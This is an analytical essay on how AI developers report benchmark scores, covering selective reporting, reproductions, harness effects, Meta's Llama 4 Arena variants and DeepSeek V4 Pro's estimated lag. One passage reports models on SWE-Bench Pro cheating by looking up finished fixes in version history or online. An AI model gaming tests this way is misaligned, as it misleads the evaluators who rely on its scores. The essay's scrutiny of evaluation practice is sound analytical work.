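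This evidence supports the claim that developers choose and describe benchmarks with an audience in mind. It is much weaker evidence of selective reporting, where a lab withholds a result because it is bad. The dataset records which benchmarks each developer featured and what ability the developer said each one measured, but it has no scores. A lab that featured its five best results could therefore look the same in the dataset as one that featured the five tests most relevant to its customers.

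Some launch tables include tests on which a competitor clearly beat the developer's own model. In OpenAI's September 2026 table for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, Astra scores 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 65.0%. That gap of 7.8 percentage points is about a third of a logit, meaning that Fable's odds of answering a question correctly were about 1.4 times Astra's.

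But one row in which OpenAI loses is not much evidence against selection elsewhere in the table. Humanity's Last Exam was the sixth most popular benchmark among closed models in 2025, so readers would probably have noticed if OpenAI had left it out and suspected a low score. A developer risks less by omitting a benchmark that few rivals report. If selection is common, developers should do better against their rivals on these optional benchmarks than on the ones everyone expects. Someone could test this by adding scores to the dataset. However, specialisation could also explain a better showing on optional benchmarks. A lab that specialises in long programming tasks, for example, would both feature more tests of them and do better on them.

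Selection also matters because of how people use the scores. In September 2024, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States for *More than Marketing?* (2024), all of whom had used benchmarks in their work or decided not to. They were comfortable using scores to compare models, but those in product development and policy often found them inadequate for substantive decisions. A low score could rule a model out, even though a high one didn't guarantee deployment. The sample was small and recruited partly through professional networks and participants' recommendations, so it can't show how common these habits are. If they are widespread, a developer that leaves out its low scores is withholding the scores that would have influenced its customers most.

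### What a system card can add

A benchmark missing from an announcement may still appear in the system card, a longer document in which the developer reports on the model's abilities and risks. Baack and colleagues excluded system cards because they wanted to study how companies present models to the general public. Their figures cover only announcements, so a developer's total published coverage may be higher.

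The difference is greatest for safety. None of the 231 featured benchmarks addressed bias, potential harms or security problems such as prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model. Developers usually report such results in the card. For example, the dangerous-capability tests in OpenAI's report on its o3 model include a version of ProtocolQA, a benchmark on laboratory protocols. Anthropic's report on Claude 4 describes a controlled trial of how much the model helped people with acquiring and planning bioweapons. Someone estimating a gap in biological or cyber capability from launch tables alone could miss the most relevant evidence.

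The extra results can be hard to compare. The original ProtocolQA is multiple-choice, but OpenAI made it open-ended so that it would be harder and more realistic. A rival's score on the original would probably be higher for the same ability. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) use this example in *STREAM (ChemBio)* to argue that developers need to document such changes. They also warn that some companies report results only for models with safeguards switched on. A model that refuses to answer a dangerous question gets the same low score as one that can't answer it.

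Developers may have the opposite incentive when they report dangerous capabilities. A high score on a programming test helps sell a model, but a high score on a bioweapons test may bring restrictions and bad publicity. A lab that withholds bioweapons results may be hiding a strength, which would make it look further behind the frontier in that area than it is. Assuming that missing scores are somewhat low, as we would for programming tests, would make this error worse.

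### Evaluation Cards

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a public tool that gathers scattered records of test runs into one database, with descriptions of the benchmarks and information about the models. The version analysed in the paper held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, from 30 organisations. Readers can trace each score to the exact test the model took. For example, a score of 99.4% for GPT-5 "on MATH" leads to Artificial Analysis's results on MATH-500, a smaller version of the benchmark. Readers could therefore spot a developer that reported results on an easy subset in place of the full benchmark.

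The tool attaches four signals to the results, and the database shows how much information is usually missing:

| Signal | What it checks | What the database shows |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the report gives settings such as the prompt and token limit | 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and metric lack at least one basic setting |
| Completeness | How much of the expected documentation exists | The median benchmark has 10.7% of it |
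| Provenance | Whether the developer or someone else reported the result | 98.2% of pairings of a model with a benchmark have results from only one party |
| Comparability | Whether set-ups and scores differ between reports | Scores differ by more than a 5% threshold in 51.9% of the groups with results from several organisations |

Developers' reports were the least complete. When a developer and outside parties both reported a result, the outside parties filled in 16.6% of the reproducibility fields and the developers filled in none. The 51.9% figure covers only the small minority of results that more than one organisation reported, which may not be typical.

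A tool like this makes missing scores easier to find. It could show that a lab reported a benchmark for its last model but not its new one, or that every close rival has a score and the lab has none. It could also show whether someone else has supplied the missing score, though the provenance figure suggests this is rare. Most missing scores mean nothing by themselves, because the database has results for fewer than 3% of the 3.7 million possible pairings of its 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

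The platform can't show whether the lab ran the missing test. Reuel and colleagues limited it to information likely to appear in published documents, because developers tend not to fill in extra forms. Their wider framework covers plans made before testing, but they leave those to separate systems where evaluators can register them.

### The STREAM standard

STREAM, a standard that McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, sets out what a developer should disclose about each test of dangerous capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. The first version covers benchmarks on chemical and biological risks. STREAM assesses how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test is.

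Its checklist includes the number of questions, the grading method, the exact model version and the active safeguards. It also includes average or maximum scores, the uncertainty, the number of runs and any results under other testing conditions. These details would reveal some forms of selective reporting within a benchmark. For example, if a developer published the best score from ten runs, a reader who knew the number of runs and the average could see how far that score was above the average.

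The checklist does not require a list of every benchmark the developer ran. A lab that ran five biology tests and reported three of them in full could satisfy every item for those three, and readers would learn nothing about the other two. One item that comes closer to addressing this covers whether the report states what results would have proved its conclusions wrong, and whether the developer registered those conditions in advance. If the advance plan named all five tests, readers could see that two scores were missing.

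STREAM also has a procedure for results that are too sensitive to publish, such as details that could help someone make a weapon. The developer shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and prints the body's statement in its report. McCaslin and colleagues propose this for dangerous information, but it could also work for withheld scores. After seeing the developer's full test records, the body could confirm how many benchmarks the developer ran and whether the unpublished results were worse than the published ones, without revealing the scores.

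## Whether reported scores hold up when others rerun them

A developer that publishes a false score risks exposure if someone else repeats the test. Epoch AI compared its own results on one benchmark, GPQA Diamond, with the scores published by eight developers and found no significant difference for any of them. For each developer, it used the best-performing model released between 2023 and 2025 that had both a published score and an Epoch AI result.

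Epoch AI used a z-test, which divides the difference between the two scores by the standard error of Epoch AI's result. For GPT-5 that is (85.7 − 84.5) / 2.2 = 0.55. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 59% of the time, so the p-value is 0.59, above the 0.05 cutoff for significance.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
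| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | 0.32 |

Mistral had not published a GPQA result for its model, so Epoch AI substituted one from an outside evaluator that the company had endorsed. The other seven published scores are the developers' own.

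### How large an error the comparison could miss

A difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant. This threshold is 3.9 points for Grok 4 and 6.3 points for Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1. If a lab had overstated its score by exactly that much, the test would have detected it about half the time. With a standard error of 2.7 points, the test would detect a 3-point overstatement about one time in five.

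A 3-point error in a score can substantially change an estimated gap. CAISI measured GPT-5.5 at 96% on GPQA Diamond and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 90%. If a lab trailing by that much overstated its score by 3 points, the gap would appear half as large, and a test like Epoch AI's would probably not detect the overstatement.

Pooling the models gives a tighter limit on overstatement. Six of the seven self-reported scores are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across all seven is 1.1 points. If the errors are independent, that average has a standard error of 1.0 point. The difference could therefore be due to chance, and an average overstatement of much more than 3 points is unlikely.

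Epoch AI's standard errors are probably too large for this comparison, though. They are close to what you get by treating the benchmark's 198 questions as a random sample from a much larger pool. At a score of 72%, for example, √(0.72 × 0.28 / 198) is 3.2 points, the same as the standard error for DeepSeek R1. But the developers and Epoch AI used the same questions, so an unusually easy or hard set would have moved both scores together. The seven differences do vary less than you would expect from those standard errors, with a standard deviation of only 1.0 point. If you calculate the standard error from that spread instead, the average difference of 1.1 points is about three standard errors above zero.

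Seven selected models are weak evidence, but it seems plausible that reported scores really do run about a point high. This could happen without anyone publishing a false figure. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and sampling settings with gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model, the model's average GPQA Diamond scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and scores varied about as much when the settings stayed the same. A lab that tried a few reasonable set-ups and kept the best result could easily gain a point. If all labs did this to the same extent, the estimated gap between them would hardly change.

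### Harder and newer tests

GPQA Diamond is now a poor benchmark for detecting overstated scores, because the leading models score so close to 100% that labs have very little room to exaggerate. On Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page, GPT-6 Astra ranks first with 96.3%, or about seven wrong answers.

*Close, But How Close?* (2026), from the AI safety research fellowship SPAR, makes a broader comparison. Sam Donahue, a SPAR fellow, matched developers' scores with independent scores for the same model and benchmark. Across 194 pairs on 15 benchmarks, the developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6), a much larger gap than in Epoch AI's comparison. Donahue's *About This Project* (2026) reports that this gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese labs, so the average difference between the two countries'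 scores may be less distorted than the scores themselves.

The 5 points can't all be attributed to inflated figures. According to SPAR's *How We Built This*, a language model matched the names of models and benchmarks across databases, and also judged whether the test set-ups were comparable when the records didn't make that clear. An audit of the project's method found 27 problems, including a bias towards reasoning versions of models. If the matching paired a developer's score at a high reasoning setting with an independent score at a lower one, the two could be far apart even if both were correct.

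*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit separate from the government's CAISI, tested the effect of set-up more directly. SWE-Bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench Verified, has 731 public programming tasks in several languages. CAIS ran OpenAI's models both in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, and in Terminus-2, a plain agent that gives a model only a command line. It ran Anthropic's models only in Terminus-2.

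| Model | Developer's score | CAIS, Codex | CAIS, Terminus-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7 | 54.7 | 50.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4 | 50.7 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.4 | 52.1 | 37.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4 | – | 56.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6 | – | 51.4 |

In Codex, the OpenAI models scored below their published figures, but within 4 points of them. In Terminus-2, a plainer agent, they fell 7 to 16 points short, while Anthropic's models matched or beat their published scores. GPT-5.4 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 4.3 points in the developers' own figures but trailed it by 6.2 in Terminus-2. Which company ranked higher therefore depended on the harness, even though CAIS could roughly reproduce each company's figures.

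CAIS also found that a model with a command line could sometimes cheat by looking up the finished fix in the project's version history or on the internet. CAIS blocked both routes but warned that other copies of the benchmark might still allow them. If a developer and an outside evaluator both left the routes open, their scores could match and still be too high.

### CAISI's reproductions

CAISI reproduced the published GPQA Diamond score of DeepSeek V4 Pro and later that of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also reports a match with Z.ai's score on the mathematics competition AIME 2026. CAISI ran both models on its own servers, which is a stronger check than querying a developer's online service because it shows that the downloadable model can reach the published score.

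CAISI was checking its own set-up, not auditing the developers. For GLM-5.2, it was also checking whether the compressed version it ran performed as well as the full one. An evaluator who uses a published score this way looks for faults in their own configuration if their result is low, and stops looking once it matches. Agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the evaluator had not known the developer's score.

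Evaluators have good reason to check for faults in how a test was run. When Epoch AI ran the same open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosting companies, some hosts rejected requests because of rate limits, and others cut responses off early. Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the computing set-up alone can shift scores on agentic coding tests by several percentage points, sometimes more than the gap between the leading models.

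Most technical faults lower a score, since a failed request or an incomplete answer rarely counts as correct. Independent results will therefore tend to fall below developers' results even if the developers are honest, which may explain part of the 5-point difference Donahue found. Independent scores can also rise later with no change in the model. Epoch AI overhauled its agent software, test environments and token limits in February 2026, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that models then did significantly better. Anyone comparing a lab's figure with Epoch AI's a month earlier might have wrongly suspected the lab of inflating its score.

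### Two correct scores for one model

The harness made a much larger difference on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, gives Astra two scores that it published on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The lower score comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The higher one comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The two headline scores also used different reasoning settings. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter. With reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7% in the Provider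 Adapter.

OpenAI had investigated the same effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the oldest messages instead of dropping them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

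OpenAI put the 99.9% near the top of its launch announcement for Astra. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many people, including TNW, then compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness, the Standard one. That comparison puts the models 92 points apart, but the difference is 55 points when both use the Standard harness. Sol's 38.3% can't replace the 7.8% in the comparison, because it comes from the public games and the other scores come from a semi-private set.

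OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings it uses in its own products. ARC Prize regards its Standard harness as the fair way to compare companies, and now reports results from both setups. Either approach can help estimate the gap between two models if both get the same treatment. Product settings are closer to what customers use, but Epoch AI warns that customising the harness for each model risks tuning it to the benchmark.

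Small changes to the prompt can also affect scores. CAISI ran its mathematics tests of GLM-5.2 with a prompt from Z.ai that told the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Without it, the scores were 5 to 10% lower. GLM-5.2 scored 95.5% on PUMaC 2024, close to GPT-5.5's 96.4%. A drop to 88% would cut its odds of solving a problem by almost two thirds. That is nearly 200 points on CAISI's ability scale, or about two fifths of the gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5. An overall estimate would change much less, because mathematics is only one part of CAISI's suite, but a reader with only the mathematics scores could mistake the effect of a missing prompt for a large difference in ability.

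A harness distorts the estimated gap less if it lowers every model's score equally. On SWE-bench Verified, where CAISI's scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', DeepSeek V4 Pro lost about 5 points more than Claude Opus 4.6. DeepSeek's software may have suited its own model, or CAISI's agent and token budget may have lowered that model's score.

### Scores that no one has rerun

Most launch tables have had little outside checking. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight language models and found that only eight included any third-party evaluation. In 22 of the reports, the developers had copied some or all of the rivals' scores from other reports. In only eight had they rerun the rival models under a single set-up. When a rival's score was copied, rerunning only the new model is not enough to check the gap, because the two scores may come from different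 harnesses.

Outsiders also check some benchmarks more than others. Reuel and colleagues found that results reported only by the developer were more common on agentic benchmarks (15.1%), where the harness matters most, than on safety benchmarks (0.8%). GPQA Diamond, by contrast, is public, short and easy to run, so a lab that published a false score on it would have a good chance of being caught. Accurate GPQA scores are therefore only weak evidence that a lab's scores are accurate on tests that outsiders rarely rerun.

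Large misstatements of scores on well-known public benchmarks appear to be rare, and differences in the evaluation harness plausibly explain most of the sizeable disagreements. Reruns don't address omissions, because an evaluator can only reproduce a published score. Epoch AI's comparison included no GPQA score from Mistral for its model, so the z-test compared two outside measurements. Their agreement doesn't show whether Mistral never ran GPQA on the model or ran it and didn't publish the result.

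## Llama 4 and the unpublished Chatbot Arena variants

In April 2025, Meta advertised a Chatbot Arena score from a model it had not released. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) introduced two open-weight models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April, and gave a rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of Maverick. The software developer Simon Willison noted in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that Maverick was second on the leaderboard, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but later added a correction that the second-placed model was not the one people could download.

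Meta said it had tuned the experimental version for conversation, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. The leaderboard's operator, LMArena (now Arena), added the released version, which ranked 32nd, below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. A rank can exaggerate the difference, and The Decoder noted that many of the models had only marginally different scores.

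The operator partly blamed Meta. In a statement of 8 April that Willison (2025) quotes, it said Meta had not interpreted the operator's policy as expected of developers, and should have been more open about customising the model to appeal to voters. The operator also published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results and promised to change its rules.

The two versions' ranks imply very different lags. Second place behind a model released in March would put Meta only weeks behind the frontier. Placing 32nd implies a lag of at least five months, because even the updated versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro dated from 2024.

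### How votes become a rating

A Chatbot Arena user types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. The Arena instead fits a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a rating R so that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

This is the logistic curve from item response theory again, with an opponent in place of a task. The fitting procedure chooses the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Two models with equal ratings each win half the time, a model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of the time, and a model with a 400-point lead has ten-to-one odds of winning. Meta called its score an "ELO", after the chess rating system that the Arena used at first.

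Ratings have sampling error because each model gets a limited number of votes. For evenly matched models, the standard error is about 347/√n points after n votes, which is 11 points at 1,000 votes and 6.3 at 3,000.

### Counting the private variants

Developers can test models on the Arena under code names before releasing them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated how much developers used this option. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

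"The Leaderboard Illusion" analyzes data on two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Chatbot Arena's operator removes private tests from the data it releases, so the researchers also collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and prompted the anonymous models to identify themselves. They used the answers to attribute 27 private variants on the main leaderboard to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. They found another 16 Meta variants on the separate leaderboard for images.

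A model's responses about who built it are unreliable evidence of its origin. Some of the operator's own experimental systems, which pass prompts on to other companies' models, gave responses identifying themselves as ChatGPT, trained by OpenAI. Responses from a model that someone else had built on Llama might likewise name Meta. On the other hand, responses from 14 private models never identified an owner, and some of those models could also have been Meta's. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they may have misattributed some models.

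The 27 variants may not all have been candidates for the same release, since Meta was also working on Scout and a larger model called Behemoth. Singh and colleagues had no access to the private variants' scores, so they could not tell how far the published score of 1417 was above the others.

### The best of 27 equal models

If a lab publishes one variant's Chatbot Arena rating and withholds the others because they were lower, it is reporting selectively, just as it would be if it published only its best five benchmarks out of ten. In this case, the lab is choosing among models rather than among tests of a single model.

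Suppose all 27 variants are equally good. Their measured ratings will still differ by chance, and the highest of 27 draws from a bell curve lies on average 2.0 standard deviations above the centre. With 3,000 votes each, the winner's rating is therefore about 2.0 × 6.3 = 13 points too high. The same calculation for other cases gives these overstatements, in Arena points:

| Variants tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
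|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 | 8 |

A 13-point advantage is small. It would raise a model's expected win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to about 52%, but it could still move the model up several places where ratings are close together.

Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains from a simulation in which the variants differed in quality. They gave inconsistent figures for the gain, about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. The first figure implies that the variants' ratings had a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second implies about 27. The size of the gain depends almost entirely on this assumed spread, and only Meta and the operator have the ratings that would show how much Meta's variants differed.

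Cohere also tested multiple submissions on the real leaderboard. It entered two identical copies of its small model, Aya Vision 8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about 20 points each way, so chance could easily explain the 17-point difference. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. If the margins are the usual 95% intervals, that difference is more than two standard errors, so the second version was probably better at winning votes. By publishing only the higher score, Cohere would have gained 38 points over the lower score but only 19 over the average of the two.

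### The operator's reply

Arena disputed both the size of the effect and the idea that it was a fault. Its own analysis found a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table above. It objected that the 100-point figure came from bell curves with an arbitrarily chosen variance. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, makes the same criticism and puts the effect for identical models at a tenth or less of the claimed size. Arena also argued that the bias disappears as new votes come in after release. If a winning variant starts 13 points too high after 3,000 votes, 3,000 new votes would halve the error.

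Arena then defended the practice itself. It reasoned that any larger gain has to come from a model that people really do prefer, and that helping developers find their best model is "a good thing". The bell-curve arithmetic partly supports this. If the 27 variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, a value Singh and colleagues use as an illustration, the top scorer's measured rating is about 42 points above the variants' average. Around 38 of those points are a real advantage and only 4 are luck. If the developer releases that variant, its customers get nearly all of the measured advantage.

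The reply made several other points:

- Arena had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, so there was no secret rule.
- Any developer could submit as many variants as the system had room for. Cohere had tested nine since January 2025, counting image models, which was two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI.
- The two identical Aya models had overlapping margins of error, so their scores did not show that the same model could get substantially different results.
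- Open models accounted for 40.9% of the leaderboard's activity, not the 8.8% that Arena read in the study.
- Arena shows the best models more often to give users a better experience, whoever made them.

The disagreement over open models is mostly about definitions. Singh and colleagues put fully open-source models at 8.9% of the data and other open-weight models at 29.7%. The two add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's number.

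Willison thought the first public replies from Chatbot Arena's operator had skipped the main problem. If a company can test dozens of models and quietly withdraw all but the highest scorer, the leaderboard rewards gaming, and the public learns less about how consistently the company builds good models.

Arena's defence is persuasive for someone choosing a chatbot, but weaker for someone estimating a capability gap. Some of the 38 points of real advantage in the example might come from greater ability, and some from a chattier style that voters like. A developer that uses Arena ratings to choose which model to release will tend to look better on the Arena than on other tests, even after fresh votes have removed the effect of luck.

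Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a Cohere model with different shares of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the win rate against a small Llama model rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while accuracy on MMLU hardly changed, from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena countered that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the result does not show how much a model would gain with human voters. The gain may well be different with human voters, but the experiment does show that training can improve results on Arena-style prompts without improving general knowledge.

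Private testing can supply such data because developers that serve their own models see every prompt the Arena sends them. Users often repeat prompts, and 7.3% of those Cohere received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

### What the Arena has changed

Maverick fell to 32nd place mainly because the released version was a different model from the experimental one. The selection effect is too small to explain the fall. Luck among 27 variants adds about 13 points, and fresh votes for the experimental version would have removed only those points. Arena's rules now directly address substituting one model for another.

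Under Arena's policy, last updated on 30 April 2026, a developer that wants a score at launch must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, or if the developer does not release the model within two weeks of the score, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. The developer must also keep the model available to Arena for at least 30 days.

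Arena still lets developers choose among variants. According to its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers may test several versions before a release, and Arena shares those results with them privately. Arena marks the released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. In its 2025 reply, it had planned a similar label only when a developer tested more than ten models in parallel. Arena also now shows the range of ranks that a model's margin of error allows, which makes it harder to mistake a few points' difference for a clear lead.

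These changes reduce the part of the bias that comes from luck. Readers can't learn from them how many variants a developer tried or how the others scored. Singh and colleagues had asked for every tested variant's score to be published permanently and for a public limit on private variants, suggesting three at a time.

### Llama 4's launch claims and outside tests

Separately from Maverick's Arena rating, Meta reported that the model beat GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash across a broad range of benchmarks and roughly matched DeepSeek V3 on reasoning and coding. According to Fortune (2026), a former Meta executive denied accusations that the company had trained on test sets. Epoch AI reran GPQA Diamond and found no significant difference from Meta's 69.8%, although a rerun can't rule out contamination.

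The Arena result does not show that Meta's scores were false, because Maverick could beat GPT-4o on exams and still rank below it with voters. Meta's choice of rivals was the more important limitation. GPT-4o first came out in May 2024, and Meta's announcement did not compare Maverick with any of the reasoning models that had since advanced the frontier. DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, had a published GPQA Diamond score of 71.5%. Adding that result would have put Maverick slightly behind an open-weight model two and a half months older, instead of ahead of the field.

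Meta said that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro on "several" science and mathematics benchmarks. Behemoth was still in training, so outsiders could not check those results or run the tests that Meta left out.

The Decoder reported that both models also struggled with long documents in outside tests. Meta advertised that Scout could handle 10 million tokens at once, but had trained it on inputs of only up to 256,000 tokens. Meta's *Llama 4* page gives results on MTOB, a translation test that requires reading half or all of a book, and describes its long-context tests as internal runs.

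Readers can miss a published score because of a labeling error, and the same page almost certainly contains one. It lists 69.8% for Maverick under DocVQA, a test of reading documents, but gives Maverick 94.4% on that test a few rows earlier. The notes mention GPQA Diamond, which has no row of its own, so the 69.8% probably belongs to that test. Someone compiling scores from this page would record no score for GPQA Diamond and a poor result for document reading.

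### Muse Spark

A year later, Meta replaced Llama with a new family of models. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) announced the first on 8 April. According to *Life After Llama*, Muse Spark led on some health and multimodal benchmarks (those that combine text with images or other media) but fell short in coding and agentic work. These results were more useful to readers than Llama 4's headline claims because they showed where Meta was behind as well as where it led.

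Meta's next release, Muse Spark 1.1, revealed less about the gap. Fortune reported that Meta launched the model in July 2026 without saying how it compared with the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Leaving out the newest rivals can hide much of the gap even if every score is accurate. The software engineer Addy Osmani was encouraged by the progress since the first version but hoped that Meta would clarify its benchmark methods.

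Muse Spark is also a closed model, so an outside evaluator has to trust that the version Meta serves for testing is the one customers get.

Fortune found one outside comparison, a leaderboard for an open-source coding benchmark, on which Muse Spark 1.1 trailed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Coding was already a weakness of the April model, so Meta probably looks further behind on that leaderboard than it would on a broader set of tests.

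## DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months behind or eight

CAISI got the two-month figure from DeepSeek's launch table, where V4 Pro looks about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both then about two months old. DeepSeek never stated that figure, and it gave a longer estimate in the text of *DeepSeek-V4*. The paper reports that V4 Pro beats GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard reasoning benchmarks but falls slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests that it trails the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months". Willison quoted this passage on 24 April, a week before CAISI published its evaluation, so DeepSeek did not add it in response. CAISI compared its result with DeepSeek's table and did not mention the passage.

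### What DeepSeek published

The estimate of three to six months covers only reasoning. DeepSeek wrote that V4 Pro led the open models on general knowledge but trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro. It rated V4 Pro level with Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on agentic tasks and slightly worse than the closed models. In its internal coding tests, V4 Pro came close to Claude Opus 4.5. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* treats these statements together as a concession that V4 Pro matches models about half a year old. On that reading, DeepSeek's statements imply a gap of about six months, only about two months less than CAISI's estimate of eight.

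The launch table gives a different impression depending on which rival a reader looks at:

| Closed rival | Benchmarks with both scores | V4 Pro ahead | Rival ahead | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21 | 8 | 13 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17 | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21 | 11 | 9 | 1 |

V4 Pro loses to Opus on 13 benchmarks, mostly by small amounts, and wins some of the others by a lot. Its average over the 20 benchmarks scored in percentages is one percentage point higher than Opus's. But it beats all three closed models on only one of the 22 benchmarks, Apex Shortlist, a set of competition mathematics problems. On two programming benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and Codeforces, it beats the only two closed models that have scores. Compared with the best closed model on each benchmark, V4 Pro is 4.9 percentage points behind on average. That comparison is harsh, since no single rival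 was best at everything and some of the top scores will have been lucky.

DeepSeek also published results where V4 Pro was far behind Gemini. V4 Pro scored 38.3% to Gemini's 60.9% on Apex, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 57.9% to Gemini's 75.6% on SimpleQA-Verified, which tests factual knowledge with short questions. A lab that wanted to hide every weakness would have left out both results. However, the table has no tests of cyber security and no abstract puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-2.

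Comparing V4 Pro with newer models would have made the gap look larger. *Model Drop*, a newsletter review of the release, compares it with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and finds it behind on every benchmark for which both sides had scores, usually by 3 to 15 points. The review calls V4 Pro close to the frontier as of 1 April and a generation behind as of 23 April. DeepSeek could hardly have tested models that came out just before its own, so their absence from its table is weak evidence that it chose weaker models for comparison. But those newer models were already out by May, so a reader who then treated the closed models in the table as the frontier would have underestimated the gap.

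### How CAISI reached eight months

CAISI ran V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains. It then fitted the one-parameter IRT model, in which each AI model has one ability and each task one difficulty, to results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models. This method can compare two models that were run on different benchmarks by using other models that were run on both. V4 Pro's estimated ability was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

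CAISI put Claude Opus 4.6 at 999, between GPT-5.5 at 1260 and V4 Pro at 800. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro multiplies the odds of success by 3^(460/200), or about 12.5. Under the fitted model, if V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it 93% of the time, and Opus, 199 points above V4 Pro, would solve it about 75% of the time.

The benchmark scores look less lopsided than this. GPT-5.5 scored 78% on PortBench and V4 Pro 44%, so GPT-5.5's overall odds of solving a task were only 4.5 times as high. The factor of 12.5 applies to a single task, and the overall ratio is lower because a benchmark also contains tasks that both models solve or both fail. Suppose that, of 100 tasks, both models solve 20, neither solves 40, and V4 Pro has an even chance on each of the other 40, where GPT-5.5's odds are 12.5 times as high. V4 Pro would score 40% and GPT-5.5 57%, so GPT-5.5's overall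 odds would be only about twice as high.

CAISI gives V4 Pro's score a 95% margin of error of 28 points. If GPT-5 also scored near 800, the US frontier gained about 460 points in eight months, or nearly 60 a month, so 28 points is about half a month of progress. Random error in the fit is therefore too small to explain the difference between two months and eight. The choice and weighting of benchmarks can have a much larger effect.

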